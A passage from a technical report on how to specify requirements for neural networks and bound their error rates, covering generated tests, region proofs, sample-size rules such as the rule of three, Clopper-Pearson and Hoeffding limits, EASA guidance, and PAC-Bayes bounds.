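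For digits, faces and driving, the generated images satisfied their preconditions 91.9% of the time, according to classifiers trained to recognise the glossary terms, but the average for driving scenes was only 82.3%. Some of the apparent mismatches were errors by the classifiers, which had been trained on imperfect labels. Of ten face images that people had labelled as having both eyeglasses and wavy hair but that the classifiers rejected, one showed no glasses and four showed no wavy hair.

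The tests produced failures for 17 of these 19 requirements. To see how many were real, several of the authors examined 30 failed tests in each of the ten cases with the lowest pass rates. They report false positive rates below 11.5%, but these are shares of all tests, not of failures, so a rate can be low even when every failure is false. For example, one driving requirement said that the car must accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. All 30 failed tests they examined did show a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The false positive rate was still only 11.3%, because only about that share of the tests failed.

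The generator had apparently not learned the distance properly. Mozumder and colleagues removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, so that the remaining examples differed more clearly from the forbidden case, then adjusted the generator again. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and its image also broke the precondition.

The requirement to slow down at a red or yellow light had a different problem. The network failed it very often, and the images did show a red light, but so far down the road that a driver would not necessarily slow down yet. A correct network could therefore break the requirement. Mozumder and colleagues suggest limiting it to lights within, for example, 25 metres.

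The main example has a similar flaw. A gap of 10 metres is less than two seconds' travel only at speeds above 18 kilometres an hour. In a slow queue, a driver may legally be within 10 metres of the car ahead, and has to accelerate when the queue moves off. A single camera image doesn't show the car's speed, so some apparent violations may be good driving.

Other failures look like real mistakes. The face classifier missed eyeglasses plainly visible in the generated pictures, and a comparison with the tests it passed suggests that gender may play a part. The three animal classifiers failed a total of 932 insect tests, and about a third of these failures were shared by all three. Among these shared failures, the most common wrong answers were "cardoon" and "daisy", because the pictures showed insects sitting on large flowers. Whether "daisy" is wrong for a picture of a moth on a daisy depends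 on what the developers want from the classifier.

### A world small enough to specify

S can be written in full if the world is simple enough. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) gives the example of a straight road with a centre line and two side lines, under a black sky. A camera at a fixed height can move sideways across the road and turn. A network receives the camera's 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image and has to return the camera's sideways position and angle.

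Yang and Rinard specified the possible states of the world rather than describing the pictures directly. The states are all positions up to 40 units from the centre line (a unit is about 5 centimetres) and all angles up to 60 degrees either way. They also specified how the camera turns a state into a picture, by tracing a ray from each pixel to the road or the sky. The valid inputs, V, are the pictures that the camera can take from those states. Each picture's right answer comes from the state that produced it, which is known.

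There are infinitely many states, so their program, Tiler, divides them into small cells and treats each cell as a whole:

1. It takes a cell, for example all positions from 10.0 to 10.1 and all angles from 20.0 to 20.1 degrees.
2. It calculates the lowest and highest brightness that each pixel can have for any state in the cell.
3. A solver finds the lowest and highest outputs that the network can give for any image within those brightness ranges.
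4. The program compares these outputs with the true values in the cell. If the position output lies between 9.4 and 10.9, the error is at most 0.9, which is the distance from 10.0 to 10.9.

The largest error limit over all the cells holds for every valid image. The network in the study was never off by more than 12.66 units (about 63 centimetres) in position or 7.13 degrees in angle. These limits are somewhat too high, because the brightness ranges include images that the camera could never take. The largest errors that Yang and Rinard found by trying individual states were 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees.

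With these limits as the tolerances, the network meets the probabilistic condition for any input distribution, even with ε = 0. With smaller tolerances, whether it meets the condition can depend on the distribution. For example, the proven position error is below 2.65 units for 99% of the states, by area. At that tolerance, the error rate for position is therefore at most 1% if all states are equally likely, but it could be far higher for a vehicle that spent most of its time in the remaining 1% of states.

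The calculation involved 960,000 cells with four optimisation problems each, and took about 15 hours on 40 processors. That is manageable for a world with two variables. Adding a third variable, such as the camera's height, with 1,000 steps would increase the number of cells to 960 million, and the calculation would take about 1.7 years on the same processors. An open road also has other vehicles, pedestrians, bends, shadows, rain and worn paint, each of which takes many variables to describe.

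The other obstacle is that someone has to write down how the scene produces the picture, and more computing power would not remove it. Yang and Rinard expect their method to work where a few variables describe the world and a precise model of the camera exists. A photograph of a real road contains dirt, reflections and sensor noise that their ray tracing leaves out, so the proof does not cover it. They also know of no practical way to check whether an image belongs to the valid set. A program can check whether the image falls within the brightness ranges of some cell, but this shows only that the network's answer is close to its answer for some valid image nearby.

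### Estimating how often a requirement holds

When testers can't prove that a network meets a written requirement on every input, they can estimate how often it breaks the requirement by drawing inputs at random and counting the violations. They don't need labels if a program can check the requirement.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of samples this takes. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the violation rate is at most 10%, to within 0.1 percentage points and with 99% confidence. The usual approach is to estimate the rate to that precision, which takes more than 55 million samples by the standard formula the paper uses. But if the true rate is 30%, a rough estimate is enough to show that it is more than 10%. The paper's program therefore starts with rough comparisons and makes them finer only if the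 answer is still unclear. It needs 4,246 samples when the true rate is 30%, and about as many as the usual approach when the rate is very close to 10%.

The program needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks too large for a verifier. Baluta and colleagues used it on image classifiers with tens of millions of neurons to check whether fewer than 0.1% of random small changes to an image alter the answer. The result applies only to the distribution the samples come from, so it does not cover someone who searches for a harmful change instead of picking one at random. A tester who wants a lower limit on the error rate in use has to sample from D.

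A single rate does not show where the violations are. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues list the regions of the input space in which a network satisfies a requirement. Their program draws 3,500 random points from a region. It records the region as safe if the network satisfies the requirement on all of them, and as unsafe if the network violates it on all of them. Otherwise it cuts the region in half and examines each half, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

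A region labeled safe can still contain a few violations that the sample missed. But if the network broke the requirement on more than 0.5% of a region, the chance that 3,500 random points would all satisfy it is less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 40 million. So even with 10,000 regions, we can be 99.9% confident that the network satisfies the requirement on at least 99.5% of every region labeled safe.

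Marzari and colleagues tried this on networks from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. For one network, the program found 2,462 safe regions in 27 seconds, which together cover 97.47% of the inputs to which the requirement applies. The true safe share, estimated from a million random samples, is 99.25%. The program's figure is lower because it leaves out small pieces near the boundary that it cannot classify as safe or unsafe. Another network satisfied the requirement on every sampled point, and a conventional verifier confirmed that it had no violations.

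These percentages are shares of volume, so they count every combination of input values equally. Aircraft meet some combinations much more often than others. A network that breaks a requirement on 0.75% of the volume could therefore break it in a much larger or smaller share of real encounters.

### Who writes the requirements?

AI can now write machine-checkable proofs about ordinary software, where a property such as "this program never reads outside its own memory" has an exact meaning. Networks that interpret images lack an equally exact statement of what they should do.

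In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call constructing precise specifications a persistent bottleneck. They point out that safety rules for vehicles and drones concern objects and the distances between them, not pixels. They propose first turning camera images into an explicit description of the scene, so that engineers can state and check requirements on that description. The network that produces the description can still be wrong, as a specification network can.

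Zheng and colleagues also suggest using language models to draft requirements from traffic laws and accident reports, and other tools to check the drafts. One existing system, TARGET, translates traffic rules into a small formal language and then into simulated driving scenes. They insist on independent checks because a plausible requirement may still be incorrect. Automatic checks can establish that a draft is consistent and physically possible, but the rule about red lights would have passed both checks. People discovered its fault only when they looked at the images the network had failed on.

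## How many labelled inputs does it take to show the bound?

Testers can use most written requirements only to show that a network is wrong too often. To show that it is right often enough, they usually draw inputs at random from the input distribution D, label each with the right answer, and count the network's errors. The number of inputs they need depends on ε, the confidence they want, and how many errors they find.

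### A test without errors

Suppose a network's error rate is exactly ε. It gets a randomly drawn input right with probability 1 − ε, and n independent inputs all right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A worse network has a smaller chance of getting them all right. The tester therefore chooses n so that:

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

A network that fails the condition then has at most a δ chance of making no errors on the test. If the tester sees no errors, the test shows the bound at confidence 1 − δ.

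Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε), which is about ln(1/δ)/ε when ε is small. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε inputs. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Error bound ε | Inputs without error, 95% confidence | Inputs without error, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |
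| One in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more inputs, but dividing ε by ten multiplies the number of inputs by ten. The required sample size doesn't depend on how many valid inputs exist, so a sample of 299 is as good for a trillion possible images as for a thousand, provided that the tester draws it from D.

The 95% describes how the test performs over many samples, not the probability that a network which passed meets the bound. If developers submitted 1,000 networks with error rates just above 1%, about 50 would pass the 299-input test, and all 50 approvals would be wrong. How far to trust one approval depends partly on prior evidence, from outside the test, about how good such networks usually are.

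A network that meets the bound can still fail the test. One with an error rate of 0.5%, half of what ε = 0.01 allows, gets all 299 inputs right only 22% of the time. Even a network with an error rate of 0.1% fails about one time in four. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses the term "certificate availability" for the chance of passing and recommends calculating it before the test.

### When the network makes errors

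Testers can allow a few errors if they use more inputs. For ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, they need 473 inputs to allow one error, 628 to allow two and 773 to allow three. A network with an error rate of 0.1% passes the 628-input test about 97% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives similar figures for controllers, counting each complete run as one input. Showing a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, or 132 if three fail.

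Testers must choose the plan before they start. Suppose a tester runs 299 inputs, finds one error, and then continues to 473 in the hope of finding no more. A network with an error rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) avoids this problem with limits that remain valid whenever the tester stops, though these are wider than limits for a fixed number of inputs.

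A tester can calculate an upper limit on a network's error rate instead of only passing or failing it. Clopper and Pearson published the exact method in 1934. If the network made E errors on n inputs, the limit is the error rate u at which a network would make E or fewer errors with probability exactly δ. A network with a higher error rate would make so few errors with probability less than δ. The test shows the bound if u is at most ε. With no errors, (1 − u)ⁿ = δ, which gives the no-failure rule.

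The limit moves towards the measured error rate as the sample grows. For a measured rate of 10%, *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) lists limits at 90% confidence of 17.8% for 5 errors in 50, 15.0% for 10 in 100 and 13.3% for 20 in 200.

A simpler limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality. It covers the average of n independent values between 0 and 1, and bounds the probability that this average falls below its true mean by t or more. The probability is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives:

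upper limit = measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For LeNet-1, with its 134 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images, the two methods give these limits at 95% confidence:

- The exact limit is about 1.545%, so the test supports any ε of 0.0155 or more.
- The Hoeffding limit is 1.34% + 1.22% = 2.56%, so by this method the test supports only an ε of 0.0257 or more.

A developer who needed ε = 0.02 could therefore show it with the exact limit but not with Hoeffding's. The same test also rules out ε = 0.01, because a network with an error rate of 1% would make 134 or more errors less than once in 1,000 tests. (All this takes the labels as correct. Wrong labels on 0.15% of the images could add another 0.15 percentage points to each limit.)

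Hoeffding's margin is wide because it has to hold for any error rate, including 50%, where the number of errors varies most from sample to sample. The difference is greatest when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, showing ε = 0.01 takes 14,979 inputs with Hoeffding's method instead of 299.

There is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality when each output is either right or wrong. It is useful for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, which the exact method cannot handle. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of models based on the wiring of brains, measures such a score, the loss of performance when parts of a model are simplified. With 32 draws, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.216 to the average loss at 95% confidence. By comparison, 32 right-or-wrong outcomes with no errors would give an exact limit of 0.089 on the error rate.

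### Choosing among several networks

These calculations assume that the developers settled on a network before they looked at the test results. Suppose they instead train k networks, test them all on the same n inputs, and install one that made no errors. Each network that fails the condition has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of passing. The chance that at least one of them passes is at most the sum of these chances, so it is at most k(1 − ε)ⁿ. Keeping this sum below δ requires:

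n ≥ (ln(1/δ) + ln k) / ε, approximately

Choosing among k networks thus requires about (ln k)/ε extra inputs. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the exact totals are 597 inputs for 20 networks, 986 for 1,000 and 1,673 for a million. If the developers tested 20 networks, each with a 1% error rate, on only 299 inputs, and the networks' errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%.

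When there are errors, the same argument applies with δ/k in place of δ. If LeNet-1 had been the best of 100 networks on its test set, its exact limit would rise from 1.545% to about 1.76%, and its Hoeffding limit from 2.56% to 3.29%. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies such a correction to 3,840 simultaneous decisions about which neurons belong to a circuit inside a network, and finds that the correction only about doubles the number of samples.

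Developers can avoid needing extra test inputs by choosing a network on one set of labelled inputs, the validation set, and testing only the chosen network on another. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), allows several networks to be compared on the test set, but warns that doing so without careful control invalidates the guarantee.

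### Using the same test set again and again

Correcting for repeated testing is harder when developers use each score to improve the network, because the correction must cover every network they might have produced, including those they would have built if earlier scores had been different.

If developers learn only that each version failed, and stop at the first one that passes, the next version depends only on how many have failed so far, so k is the number of attempts. An exact score gives them more information. On 1,000 inputs a score has 1,001 possible values, so there could be 1,001 different second versions and about a million different third versions. Each round can add ln 1,001, or about 6.9, to ln k, so for ε = 0.01 each round can require roughly 690 more inputs. By this calculation, a benchmark that researchers have used for years would give no guarantee.

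In practice, the damage from reusing a test set seems to be much smaller. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. But later improvements were larger on the new images than on the old ones, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. If researchers had tuned their networks to the old images, the improvements should have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy and that the new images were probably slightly harder.

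Yadav and Bottou (2019) did the same for MNIST in *Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits*. They reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the dataset's creators had left out, so nobody could have tuned a network to them. Error rates on these digits differed slightly from the published ones, and the ranking of classifiers was again broadly reliable. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and hidden scores in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants can submit repeatedly, but the study found little sign of substantial overfitting.

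This is good evidence that benchmarks can still show which of two networks is better. It is less reassuring when the goal is to limit an error rate, because a shift too small to change a ranking can exceed the margin between the limit and ε. LeNet-1's exact limit is only 0.2 percentage points above its measured error rate. Collecting a fresh test set is worthwhile for a claim about safety.

### Inputs that come in groups

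The no-failure rule multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the inputs are independent. Suppose a tester takes 300 video frames from three clips, 100 from each, and the frames within a clip are so alike that the network gets all or none of them right. The frames then count as only three inputs, so if there are no errors, the 95% limit on the error rate is 63% rather than the 1% that 300 independent inputs would give.

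Real frames are usually somewhere between identical and independent. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. For n inputs in groups of m, it is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors on two inputs from the same group. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. For 10,000 frames in clips of 100, a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective sample size of about 917, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 198. Adding more frames from the same clips hardly helps. The tester needs more clips, and the simplest sound procedure is to draw clips at random and use one frame from each.

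MNIST has a milder form of this problem. Its 10,000 test digits come from far fewer people, and someone who writes one odd-looking 4 probably writes others. The limits calculated for LeNet-1 are therefore somewhat too low for digits from new writers.

### How small does ε have to be?

For safety-critical equipment, engineers can work out ε from the tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous event. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed calculating how much a network's errors contribute to this rate. They advise using an upper limit on the error rate instead of the measured rate, and adding the chance that the computer running the network breaks down.

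Their paper has no worked example, but the calculation is short. Let H be the tolerable hazard rate per hour, d the number of times per hour that the network has to make the critical decision, and q the probability that a wrong decision leads to harm because the other safeguards fail too. The hazard rate is then d × ε × q, so the requirement is:

ε ≤ H / (d × q)

Suppose a car's automatic brakes may cause at most one collision in 10 million hours by missing a pedestrian. A pedestrian steps in front of the car once in 1,000 hours, and when the network misses one, the driver also fails to brake one time in ten. Then ε must be at most 10⁻⁷ / (10⁻³ × 0.1) = 0.001. By the no-failure rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes 2,995 encounters with pedestrians.

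The value of q must come from the cases in which the network fails. Darkness and rain make pedestrians harder for both cameras and drivers to see, so the driver may miss half of the pedestrians that the network misses, even if drivers miss only a tenth overall. With q = 0.5, ε falls to 0.0002 and the test needs about 15,000 encounters. This ε also applies only to encounters with pedestrians. An error rate over all camera images would be useless here, because nearly all of them show no one in the way.

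### Rates too small to test

The usual limit for a flight-control function whose failure could bring down an airliner is far stricter, at one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no one can show such a rate by testing. Under the no-failure rule, it would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates. This assumes that the programs fail independently, and showing that would also take an impossible amount of testing.

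Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about one half. A year without failure is therefore weak evidence that the system will run for another thousand years without failing.

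*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If the car's fatality rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Robotaxi companies can now drive hundreds of millions of miles, but they keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version don't strictly test the new one.

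For a network that classifies single images, labelling is a bigger obstacle than computing time. A computer that processes 1,000 images a second gets through three billion in 35 days, but a person who labels one every five seconds would need about 2,300 working years. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which plans random tests to reach a required failure probability, therefore recommends combining them with simulation. A simulator labels its images automatically, but the result then applies to those images. Someone still has to show that they follow D closely enough, and at one error in a billion even a tiny mismatch matters.

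A test of feasible size that finds no failures also does little to distinguish one small error rate from another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this for AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to get harmful replies from a language model. A model that gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of such prompts has a 59% chance of giving none across all 520. At half that rate, the chance is 77%, so a clean result is only slightly more likely from the safer model. The 520 prompts are enough to bound the rate at 1%, however, because the no-failure rule requires only 299, provided they are independent. Kaur examined eight such test sets and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

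Testing has to provide more of the evidence for a neural network than for ordinary software, even though it cannot demonstrate the smallest failure rates. It is fair to object that requiring such rates only of networks is inconsistent, because nobody demonstrates them for ordinary software either. Kaindl and Kramer note that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for software in cars, relies on rigorous development and does not require an explicit estimate of failure probability. But developers of ordinary software can trace each line of code back to a requirement, and no one can do this for a network's weights.

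### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA's March 2024 concept paper has two objectives on generalisation. Under LM-04, "the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Under LM-14, the applicant should "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set." The bounds are on the generalisation gap, so an applicant has to add the training error to bound the error rate.

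EASA sets no value for ε or δ. Applicants define acceptable levels for their own use and include the measured performance in the safety assessment of the whole system. The agency acknowledges that bounds calculated from a large network's complexity are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. It allows applicants to derive bounds from testing instead, which requires a large test set. If they change the data or the training after a poor result, they may need a new test set.

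For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the training data. This alone would not make the two sets independent, since neighbouring frames of a video are different data points but closely related.

A finite random sample can support a bound on the error rate, however large the input space is. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing cannot satisfy EASA's objectives by itself, because no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space. This is right about the objectives that require stable behaviour throughout the operating conditions, including rare corner cases, but it does not apply to a bound on the error rate.

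The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA took a step towards binding rules with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. Its stated purpose is to introduce "detailed specifications on artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthiness" in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. The notice was still a proposal when EASA (2026) described it to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA suggested that the authorities ask applicants how they verify that a model is "meeting generalisation and robustness properties", but again gave no number.

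Other documents are also unfinished. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds more kinds of AI and more automated operations. EASA took comments on it until 12 August. The standards body EUROCAE has been preparing ED-324, an industry standard for AI in aviation, with a target date of December 2026 according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026).

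### A proposal to fix the failure rate in advance

Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that the EU's AI Act and similar rules elsewhere require high-risk systems to be safe without stating what failure rate is acceptable. They want regulators to set that rate. In the first stage of their scheme, a public authority fixes an acceptable failure probability (δ) and the domain of inputs it applies to (ε). Their δ corresponds to ε in this report. In the second stage, the developer calculates an upper limit on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if that limit is no higher than the acceptable probability. The authority can also divide the acceptable probability among conditions such as glare or a scratched lens, weighting each by how often it occurs.

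Separating the two decisions is a good idea because the number of missed pedestrians a society should accept is not an engineering question, and because a developer who chooses ε after seeing the test results can always choose one that the network meets.

The statistical part of the proposal is much weaker. It uses RoMA, which makes small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer after each change. If these values follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a change would produce an error. A related method, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of one category and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

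Levy and Perl illustrate this with an emergency braking system and a failure probability of one in a billion, but report no measurements. They note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance. At the 99% confidence they mention, a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, roughly 500 million times as many as the no-failure rule requires. The bell curve does not solve this problem, because an event with a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size has no data to test the curve. In the comparison they cite, RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer for small collision-avoidance networks, which is far too coarse for such rates.

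They also take the figure of one in a billion from aviation, where it is a rate per hour, and compare it with a probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a single wrong image could cause the accident, the limit per image would have to be about one in 100 trillion.

The method starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly and estimates how often small changes to them cause mistakes, so it would not measure the error rate even with enough images. A network that failed to recognise 5% of pedestrians could still pass if its answers for the other 95% were stable.

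## Can the bound be shown without a large test set?

Developers usually have far more labelled inputs for training than for testing, so they could avoid a lot of labelling if the training data could also bound the error rate. Some methods replace test labels with other evidence, such as proofs that cover whole regions of inputs, or what assessors knew about the network before testing it.

### Bounds from the training data

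A bound based on the training error needs the correction for choosing among k networks, where k counts every network that training could have produced. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, state the result for M possible networks and n training examples:

error rate ≤ training error + √(ln(M/δ) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all M networks at once, so theorists call it a uniform bound.

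M is enormous even for small networks. If a computer stores each of LeNet-1's 7,206 parameters in 32 bits, M is 2 to the power of 230,592, and ln M is about 160,000. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the square root is 1.15, so the bound only guarantees an error rate of at most 115%. Theorists call a bound of 100% or more vacuous. For a network with 25 million parameters and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the same calculation gives about 1,470%.

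Counting parameter settings exaggerates the problem, because many settings compute the same function. Theorists therefore use other measures of a class's capacity, which is how many different patterns of answers its networks can produce. The best known is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the networks can sort into two categories in every possible way.

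*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed why no such measure is likely to help. Standard image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels learned to reproduce every label. On new images with random labels, any classifier is wrong about 90% of the time. A uniform bound depends only on the class of networks, the number of examples and the training error, and it must hold for every distribution, including this one. For a training error of zero, it therefore cannot be much below 90%. The same networks reach a training error of zero on the real labels, so the bound is just as high there, even if the true error rate is a few percent.

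Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that the classical theory leaves out the structure of the data. The theory allows for any distribution, however hard to learn, but photographs are quite regular. Brightness changes gradually within an object and sharply at its edges, and few pictures fall halfway between a cat and a dog. Batterman and Woodward suggest that networks rely on this structure and may fail on data without it. This is a plausible explanation of why networks generalise, but it doesn't give a number to compare with ε.

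### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds are lower for networks close to what the developers had in mind before training. They apply to a randomised network, which draws its parameters from a distribution Q each time it receives an input. One version is:

error rate ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

- Both error rates are averages over the network's random draws as well as over inputs.
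- P, the prior, is a distribution over parameters that the developers fix before they see the training data.
- Q, the posterior, is the distribution they choose after training, usually a bell curve around each trained parameter.
- KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P. If both consist of bell curves with standard deviation σ, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².
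- The logarithm is a small correction, about 9 for 55,000 examples and 95% confidence.

A larger σ reduces the divergence, but the network then has to work with less precise parameters, which usually increases its training error.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this approach on a network with about 470,000 parameters. They trained it on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, then searched for a Q that made the bound as low as possible. The divergence was 5,144 and the randomised network's training error was 2.8%. The square root in the formula above is then √(5,153/110,000) = 0.216, so the error rate is at most 2.8% + 21.6% = 24.4%. Dziugaite and Roy used a tighter version of the bound and got 16.1%.

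This was a breakthrough for the theory, since the network had more than eight times as many parameters as training examples. But the bound is a poor substitute for a test. The randomised network was wrong on 3.4% of the 10,000 test images, which gives an exact upper limit on its error rate of about 3.7% at 95% confidence. Even 500 fresh images with 17 errors would give a limit of about 5%. The bound also doesn't cover the ordinary trained network, which was more accurate than the randomised one.

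Other researchers lowered the bounds by compressing networks. If LeNet-1's parameters took 8 bits each instead of 32, ln M would fall to about 40,000 and the margin in the uniform bound would fall from 115% to 58%. The bound would then apply to the compressed network, and the developers would have to choose the compression scheme before seeing the data. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2019) combined compression with PAC-Bayes. It bounded the error rate at 46% for a compressed LeNet-5 on MNIST and 96.5% for a compressed MobileNet on ImageNet, both with random noise in the parameters. The ImageNet bound is only slightly informative, since guessing among the 1,000 classes would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

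Developers can get much lower bounds by using part of the training data to choose P and calculating the bound on the rest. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* to get a bound of about 1.5% for a randomised network on MNIST. The remaining data then serve much like a test set. If the developers kept Q equal to P, the divergence would be zero and the formula would be almost the same as Hoeffding's limit for a test. Foong and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on very small datasets in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes Be in the Small Data Regime?* and found that the best test-set bounds were still tighter.

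Researchers have also obtained bounds for language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound of about 12.1 bits per token on the average loss of a compressed model of GPT-2's size when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Random guessing gives 15.6. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the generalisation gap that shrink as models grow, if the training data grow in proportion. Both results concern average next-token loss, so they do not limit how often a model's answers are wrong.

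The bounds for image classifiers also assume that the training examples are independent draws from the input distribution D. Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out that developers often collect balanced training data so that a network performs well on every category. If a scanner network were trained on equal numbers of ones, fours and sevens, its bound would apply to that mixture and not to the digits at the first office, half of which are ones.

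### Proofs for whole regions

A test label covers one input, but a proof can cover a whole region. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network is right on every input in a region, and that an input from D falls in the region with probability p. All the network's errors are then outside the region, so:

error rate = (1 − p) × error rate outside the region

With p = 0.9, a tester can establish ε = 0.01 by showing that the error rate outside the region is at most 0.1. At 95% confidence, this takes 29 labelled inputs without an error instead of 299. The tester also has to estimate p, but this requires only unlabelled inputs and a program that checks whether each one is in the region.

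Walker and Lomuscio combine proofs with sampling in another way. They apply Hoeffding's inequality to the whole sample and adjust it for the inputs that are likely to fall in the verified region. The improvement is small. For 100 inputs at 95% confidence, a region with p = 0.21 reduces the margin from 12.2 to 11.1 percentage points. This region halves δ, the risk of a wrong approval, but Walker and Lomuscio list it as large enough to halve the bound. They also overstate how many more test inputs are needed to halve the margin, reporting 4,300% when the correct figure is 300%.

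The bigger problem is finding large regions. p has to be around 0.1, by their own account, to make a significant difference. The verified neighbourhoods that Geng and colleagues studied contained none of the MNIST test images, so p would be practically zero for those neighbourhoods. Someone also has to know S throughout the region, because a verifier can only prove what the network returns.

This is easier for numerical functions with few inputs. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method that the manufacturer Collins Aerospace has used on a network in an aircraft system. The network must approximate a function whose inputs are few, well defined and bounded. A program divides the input space into regions, and a verifier tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each region. Where the proof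 fails, the program collects or generates more data and divides the region further.

A proof of this kind requires some knowledge of how S behaves between the data points. A sufficient assumption appears in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024), which is about learning how physical systems move. It assumes a limit K on how fast the right answer can change as the input changes, called a Lipschitz bound. Let γ be the same kind of limit for the network. For an input within a distance r of a data point:

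error ≤ c + e + (K + γ)r

Here e is the difference between the network's output and the recorded answer at the data point, and c is the largest possible error in the recorded answer. Between the data point and the input, the right answer can change by at most Kr and the network's output by at most γr. If every valid input is within r of some data point, the error on any valid input is at most the largest value of this expression.

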